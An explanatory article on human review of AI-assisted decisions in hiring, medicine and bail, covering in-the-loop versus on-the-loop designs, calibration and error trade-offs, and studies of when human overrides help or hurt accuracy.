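# Human Review in AI-Assisted Decisions: When It Helps, How It Is Weighted and How to Disclose It

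## What is human-in-the-loop decision-making?

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a computer system does part of the work of a decision and a person must act on the case before the decision takes effect. Employers use it to choose whom to interview, courts to decide whom to release before trial, and hospitals to decide which patients to recall after a scan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and to machine learning, where people's corrections also help to train the model. Everyday use is looser. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", and calls it so vague that it is practically meaningless.

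### One application, from form to rejection letter

The parts of human-in-the-loop decision-making are easy to see in hiring. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence in its guide *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant in this example is invented.

A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 graduate places, a ratio the ICO's *Key findings* gives as an example. The form opens with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. Employers call these "kill questions" because a wrong answer ends the application. One applicant passes and answers some written questions in a chat window. Software analyses her answers and produces a "fit score", using weights the recruiter chose for qualities such as adaptability and resourcefulness.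 She scores 40%, which the software's maker presents as the chance that she would do well in the job. The company has set its threshold at 50%, so her name appears in red on the hiring manager's dashboard.

The manager reads the green applications carefully, then glances at the red ones and rejects all the red ones with a click. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's 2026 report on recruitment, describes a manager who works this way. That night the system emails the rejection letters. Our applicant writes back to ask for a person to look again, and a recruiter reads her answers and invites her to interview.

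The manager and the recruiter are both reviewers, people who check, change or approve an AI output in a particular case. The recruiter's invitation is an override because it departs from the AI's recommendation. Routing is the rule that determines who or what decides each case. For example, the company could have let the software reject every red application by itself and sent only the others to the manager.

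### The steps of a decision

This example has six steps. The form and the chat window gather facts. The software predicts 40%. Comparing that prediction with a threshold someone at the company set, probably months earlier, gives a recommendation, the red label. The manager's click turns the recommendation into a decision. The email carries out the decision, and the recruiter hears the appeal.

People treat these steps as one because a single piece of software can do several of them in a second. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The separation matters because a score of 40% has no effect on the applicant until someone attaches a consequence to it, and with a threshold of 30% the same score would have got her an interview. The ICO's *Introduction* to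 its recruitment report makes a related distinction between software that supports a human decision-maker and software that makes the decision. The same tool can do either, depending on how the employer uses it. The regulator does not count a kill question as a decision, because the software enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the applicant, although a person did choose the rule.

An older scheme, which *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) attributes to Parasuraman, divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It has no separate stage for the threshold or the appeal, which matter a great deal in decisions about people. Its practical lesson is still sound: designers should choose the degree of automation separately for each activity, as *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning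 and Decision Making* (2025) argues. For example, a company can automate the form and the emails and still leave every choice of candidate to a person.

### Where a person can enter

A person can take part before a case arrives, while it is open, or after it has closed. These options differ mainly in what the person can do for the applicant.

| Entry point | In the hiring case | Effect on this applicant |
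|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria and weights beforehand | The recruiter decides how much resourcefulness counts | Only through a rule that applies to everyone |
| Judging each case | The manager reads every application and decides | Direct: nothing happens until the manager acts |
| Judging exceptions only | The manager sees scores between 45% and 55% | None at 40%, because the routing passes her by |
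| Watching and stepping in | The manager can stop any rejection before the evening's emails | Direct, if the manager acts in time |
| Hearing appeals | The recruiter rereads the answers on request | Can reverse the result, if she asks |
| Auditing afterwards | An analyst studies last year's rejections | Usually none; later applicants may benefit |

When asked about human involvement, companies sometimes point to the top row, because hiring managers and psychologists helped build the model. The ICO says this work happens long before any decision about a real person, so it cannot directly alter a specific outcome. How the recruiter's weights or a reviewer's own score should enter the final result is a separate mathematical problem.

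Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, group the later entry points into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Every layer includes the roles of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. One person may hold several roles, or several people may share one. When Gaube and colleagues applied this approach to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two appointed overseers would take responsibility.

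### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when a decision cannot take effect until that person acts. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference shows when, for example, a manager who oversees a system's rejection letters goes on holiday. The letters wait if the manager is in the loop and go out anyway if the manager is on the loop.

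One software setting can make the difference. On a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts only if the person approves at one level, while at the next level up it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The scale presents this as one more step in automation, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a difference in kind, and the holiday test supports their view.

By the same reasoning, a compulsory sign-off always puts the person in the loop, however routine it has become, so our manager was in the loop when clicking through the red list. The term describes only how the process is set up. A person can be in the loop without thinking about the case, which is why the law applies a further test of whether the involvement was meaningful. Baum and Laux themselves say that someone who approves everything without real judgement provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared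 person on the loop may protect people better.

Being on the loop also takes different forms depending on when the person acts. A manager who checks the day's rejections in one batch before the emails go out can still reverse any of them, so Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring despite the delay. A manager who reads last month's rejections can only change the next round. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes an example of this later review, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance as a form of being on the loop, provided that someone can later revise the limits based on how the system behaves.

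The same manager may be in the loop for one outcome and on the loop for another. If invitations go out only when the manager clicks to approve them, but rejections go out at midnight unless the manager objects, there is a human in the loop for the people invited but not for those rejected.

Some writers use "in the loop" more broadly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including people others would place "on" the loop. They describe humans as "off" the loop only when nobody reviews or oversees the process. They deliberately use a broad definition because they study how law treats the person nearest the decision, whether or not that person can achieve anything. The narrower terms are more useful for working out what a reviewer contributes, because they show what would happen if the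 reviewer did nothing.

### What people want from human review

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop and complain that policymakers seldom say which they have in mind.

The most obvious role for a human in the loop is to catch errors. Some errors are factual mistakes. Others arise when an output that suits most cases is wrong for a particular one. For example, a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, but the patient may be a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Crootof and colleagues give the cautionary example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person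 had reviewed. Even 44% is a very high error rate, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure how much the reviewers helped.

A second purpose of human review is fairness. A score can be accurate on the data behind it and still perpetuate a bias that society rejects, and a reviewer may be there to correct for that. But fairness also includes treating similar cases alike. Software does this reliably, and a reviewer who tailors each decision to the individual case can undo it.

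The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a machine's decision about something important reduces a person to data, and the mere presence of a human restores some respect. In the weak version, the reviewer's actions matter, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or listening to her objection. A reviewer who reads nothing and hears nobody might satisfy the strong version, but the weak version would require much more and seems easier to defend.

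A human reviewer may be included for accountability, so that somebody answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept this reason where the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system.

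Another reason for human review is legitimacy. People find a decision easier to accept or contest when someone gives them reasons, and software often cannot give satisfying ones. A reviewer can, but one who does not understand the score may make up a reason afterwards. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser also ask whether it matters that a person merely appears to be in the loop.

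The remaining reasons on the list include taking over when the system breaks down, slowing a process that runs too fast and protecting jobs. Several of the nine reasons conflict with each other. An employer who hears out every rejected applicant to respect their dignity will decide more slowly and perhaps no more accurately, but may reasonably accept that tradeoff.

### Verification and judgement

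In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson divides reviewers' work into verification and judgement. Verification is checking an output against a target that someone has already specified, while judgement is choosing the target or deciding which errors to tolerate. Frederickson writes about AI tools that help researchers combine medical studies, where confirming that the software copied a figure correctly from a study is verification. Deciding whether to keep a borderline study is judgement, because it depends on whether missing a relevant study would do more harm than including an irrelevant one.

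Hiring involves the same division between verification and judgement. An employer can verify whether an applicant holds the degree she claims. In principle, it can also verify whether she would do well in the job, once it has defined "doing well" and waited a year. Choosing that definition is a judgement. A good rating from her manager, staying in the post and bringing in new customers are different targets, and no record shows which one is correct. An error rate therefore makes sense only for verification. People can argue about a judgement and give reasons for it, but they cannot score it without first making another judgement about the target.

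Frederickson concludes that adding a reviewer does not settle a question of judgement unless someone states the decision rule and the trade-off openly. Otherwise, each reviewer applies their own unstated rule. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) describe a tension between the strategic decision-maker, who introduces the system to pursue a goal, and the practical decision-maker, who makes the final decision on each case. The practical decision-maker, though usually seen as a corrective, can also work against the goal, for instance by using a threshold nobody else agreed to.

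### Calibration and the two kinds of error

A probability is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. Of all the applicants who score 40%, about 40% should do well. The invented figures below describe a perfectly calibrated score for 1,000 applicants.

| Score | Applicants | Would do well | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
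| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

With the threshold at 50%, the company interviews the 300 people in the two higher bands. Of these, 100 are false positives, people the system wrongly predicted would do well. Of the 700 people the company rejects, 200 are false negatives, who would have done well. So a perfectly calibrated score still leads to 300 mistakes. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, since a score that gave all 1,000 applicants 40% would also be calibrated but wouldn't help the company choose between them. A real employer would struggle to fill in this table because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

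Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. At 30% there are 280 false positives and only 80 false negatives; at 70% there are 20 and 320. If both errors cost the same, 50% is the best of the three, with the fewest mistakes in total. If missing a good applicant is twice as bad as interviewing a poor one, 30% is best. In general, interviewing someone whose probability of success is *p* pays off when

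*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If a false negative counts twice as much as a false positive, the right-hand side is one third, and our applicant, at 40%, gets her interview. The outcome changed because of a judgement about how serious each error is, with no change in the prediction. Checking the score more carefully would not have revealed that judgement.

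A score can be equally well calibrated for two groups of applicants and still produce different error rates. Suppose a second group of 1,000 has the table's numbers of applicants in reverse order, with 100 people scoring 20% and 400 scoring 80%, and the score is just as well calibrated for them. With a 50% threshold, the employer turns away half of those who would have done well in the first group, but one in six in the second. The employer also interviews one in six of the unsuitable applicants in the first group and half in the second. Darapaneni and colleagues state the general result that calibration, equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates cannot all hold when the groups' underlying rates of success differ. A perfect predictor would be an exception, but none exists for job applicants. An employer therefore has to give up at least one of the three, and Darapaneni and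 colleagues treat that choice as a decision for whoever governs the system.

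## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

On average, people decide better with an AI system's help than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of them alone. Both findings come largely from the same experiments, and which one matters to an organisation depends on how it would otherwise make the decision.

### Two yardsticks

Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, is a harder test because the person and AI together must do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The results for two of those tasks follow.

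| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone scored four points higher than people with its advice. People must therefore have introduced more errors than they corrected. Comparing only people with and without the AI would have shown just the gain. On the bird task, people with AI advice scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone.

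An employer who must keep a person involved for legal reasons can reasonably use the easier test, but one who is free to automate fully needs the harder one. Neither test covers dignity, accountability or other reasons for human review that have little to do with accuracy.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some experiments reported accuracy and others reported error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), with a correction for small samples:

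*g* = (average together − average of baseline) ÷ standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9)),

where *N* is the number of participants in the two groups. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pair scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
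|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A decision task here means choosing from a fixed set of options, as in hiring, bail and cancer screening. Creative tasks are open-ended, such as writing a text. The estimated gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

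The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered most. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on that person knowing when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at spotting its mistakes, while people who are worse at the task overrule it when they shouldn't. The bird and hotel review results fit this explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

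The average is a poor predictor of results in any one workplace, because results varied far more between experiments than they would by chance. It also gives all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a hospital or court might accept somewhat lower average performance if reviewers prevented a few very serious mistakes.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Without feedback or practice, participants can't learn which of the AI's recommendations to distrust.

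Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, they did better by about 0.3, but that estimate is based on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. This is plausible because a convincing explanation is useful only to someone who has learned how often such explanations are right.

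Berger and colleagues stress that the comparison is correlational. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways that helped. The direction of the effect did stay the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. Case-by-case data from three studies also showed that participants gradually learned to follow a better AI if the task gave them useful clues. Following a better AI would remove the loss, but people would still have to correct some of its errors to achieve complementarity.

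This kind of feedback is also hard to provide at work. Employers never get it for the applicants they reject, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

### Results with newer AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI that did not generate text or images. Their figures therefore can't serve as estimates for today's models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that just the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone. But stronger models outperform people on more tasks, and the older experiments found the largest losses on tasks where the AI was better.

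The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and found almost the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Without outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it, so most research on generative AI can't show whether the person added anything. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

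Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Later trials have shown a clearer advantage over clinicians working without AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work with a customised GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, against 75% with conventional resources, but the clinicians and AI together did not show an advantage over the AI alone (*AI Consilium*, 2026).

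AI help can also raise people's accuracy while making them easier to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

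Two larger experiments measured how much people could add to a recent model's accuracy if someone always knew which of them was right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 paid raters to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They chose questions on which both people and models make mistakes. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters' answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

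Almost none of that potential gain materialised. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. With this help, the raters' mistakes were more like the model's, so their opinions had much less to add. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause. They also tried automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, which averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

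*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less room for improvement. People were right where GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and combining human and model answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The gain can never exceed the model's error rate, so a reviewer can add little to a very accurate model's answers on questions of this kind.

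But there is good evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, although it comes from a different way of working, in which people converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. People alone got 55.5% right, Llama-3.1-8B 39% and GPT-4o 71%. People working with either model did better than they had alone, and those working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, which copying its answers could hardly explain.

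Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A reviewer who sees a score and a red label is in much the same position as those participants. The contrast suggests that being able to question the AI may matter, although the two experiments also used different tasks and systems.

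### The radiology experiment

These comparisons show that people often fail to combine an AI's judgement with their own, but reveal less about what goes wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

The radiologists read X-rays with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each medical condition, but it had no access to the history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Such information can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung probably indicates pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

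For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would treat or follow up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

Seeing how a radiologist changes their mind about a patient requires two readings of the same X-ray, and the radiologist may remember the first. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in three ways:

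- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining the two could still have improved on the AI alone, since a statistical formula that used both the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own reports would have beaten 86% of them.

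Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict, which shows that people had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions produced no average improvement, even though they narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the predictions.

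The average effect is small because gains and losses nearly cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy this way, because they could disregard a prediction that added no information.

To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist reached a final probability. The model uses odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

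log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Both weights equal 1 for someone who combines the evidence correctly and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 (*b*) and themselves a weight of 0.88 (*d*). The researchers call this under-response to AI "automation neglect".

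Under-response cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The other mistake, correlation neglect, could move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction. The radiologist and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already included part of the AI's evidence, but radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

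The model also predicts which readings AI help should improve and which it should worsen. In about a quarter of readings, it predicted that radiologists would move in the right direction without going too far, and their average gap from the specialists' verdict fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5% of readings, it predicted a move in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 0.042. In the remaining half, it made no firm prediction, and the gap grew by 0.032.

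Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of errors and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, the cloudy patch in the example, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. At a high enough cost, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

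This is strong evidence about how skilled professionals use a numerical prediction. The conclusion about who should decide is weaker, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated it from the experiment's results and did not test it in a hospital. They considered one condition at a time and assumed radiologists would behave the same way if they knew the AI had already removed some cases. The results date from a 2023 working paper, and the AI could not explain or discuss its predictions. The researchers leave open whether the same division would suit generative AI, and whether training could correct the two mistakes.

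### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment, has since argued with the physician-scientist Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. An article from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, describes three arrangements from their editorial:

- The AI prepares a case, for example by gathering the clinical history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
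- The radiologist reads the image, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The clinic divides the cases, with the AI handling some, radiologists handling others and the two sharing the rest.

A hospital could change whether the AI or the doctor goes first depending on the situation. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might let the AI start on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

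The radiology experiment most directly supports dividing the cases between people and AI. It also supports having the AI gather the history, because the history was what improved the radiologists' readings, though a radiologist who relies on the AI's summary may miss whatever it leaves out. There is less evidence for dividing the tasks within a case. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in their 2026 meta-analysis where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the finding is correlational. Their 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

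Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Topol also says it is too early to assess definitively how well doctors and AI work together. For now, a clinic that adopts one of these arrangements would need to compare it with both the radiologist alone and the AI alone.

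## When do human overrides improve decisions?

An override improves a decision when the reviewer has relevant information that the AI lacks. Over many cases, overrides help only if reviewers act on such information more often than on irrelevant details or prejudice.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who heard this would ignore the formula. Its designer left out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

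The broken leg, often cited in defence of human review, is a much stronger reason for an override than most, because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question by itself. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

### How selective a reviewer must be

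In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy when

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but also overturns 10% of its correct outputs, which is 90 cases. Errors rise from 100 to 130, even though this reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. To avoid adding errors overall, the reviewer could overturn at most 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or 6.7%. Reviewers have to be more selective when the AI is more accurate. If it were right in 980 cases and the reviewer still corrected 60% of its errors, the limit would be 12 of 980, or 1.2%.

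These limits assume that both kinds of error cost the same, and they shift if one kind is worse.

Whether an override improves a decision also depends on what the reviewer knows. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, divides the influences on a judge's prediction into recorded facts that the algorithm also uses, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise. It gives a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse as examples of relevant facts the algorithm lacks, and a defendant's demeanour as an example of noise. A judge who watches a defendant apologise would find it hard to separate remorse from demeanour.

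### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

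For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and previous convictions. The report also contained information the algorithm didn't use, including details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

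The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides may only reflect a different risk threshold, so they are not evidence of how well a judge can tell who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

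#### Estimating what detained people would have done

This comparison is incomplete because someone in jail can't miss a court date, so outcomes are known only for the people judges released. The algorithm would have released some of the people they detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

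Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota. Which judge a defendant faced depended on the shift, so among people arrested at a similar time and place it was close to chance. The method has three steps:

- Take all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff. For each judge, plot the share of this group the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how often the whole group would have misbehaved if everyone had gone free.
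- Repeat this for other cutoffs. The results form a curve that shows the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
- Compare each judge with the curve, allowing for chance variation in judges who heard few cases.

The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge released the same share and 17% of those defendants misbehaved, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate 3.2 percentage points above the algorithm's estimated rate.

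The method works only if the line can be extended reliably. Many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the line didn't have to be extended far. Several other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

#### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 points. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a margin of error of about 28 points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

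They also calculate that releasing everyone would have reduced the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, which suggests that the people the judges jailed were no riskier on average than the people they released. The total amount of misconduct would still have gone up, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 of every 100 defendants misbehaved, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released.

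The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This seems to reflect skill, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants with similar scores, and had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic clearly mattered.

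The better and weaker judges appeared to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers tested this by modeling each group's usual decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits consistently.

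The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much about risk. They gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, which were more predictive. They also overreacted to other people's cases. After hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

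In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. When they released someone, they relied less on money bail and more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. Supervision or treatment might itself prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' advantage could come from these measures rather than from choosing the right people to release.

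The "high-skill" group probably includes some judges who were worse than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually, so the group contains everyone whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. As a group, they still beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points, while the other judges did worse than it by 3.5 points.

### Screeners who received the wrong scores

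Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, did much better when their algorithm failed. From August 2016, the algorithm gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records from several public agencies. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

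The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Deliberately giving screeners wrong scores would be unethical, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to recalculate the scores and compare them with what the screeners had seen.

The screeners did not simply follow the tool, which would have given reports with the same displayed score the same chance of an investigation. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group, and to only 15% in the second. The screeners seem to have recognised real risk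 that the displayed score had missed.

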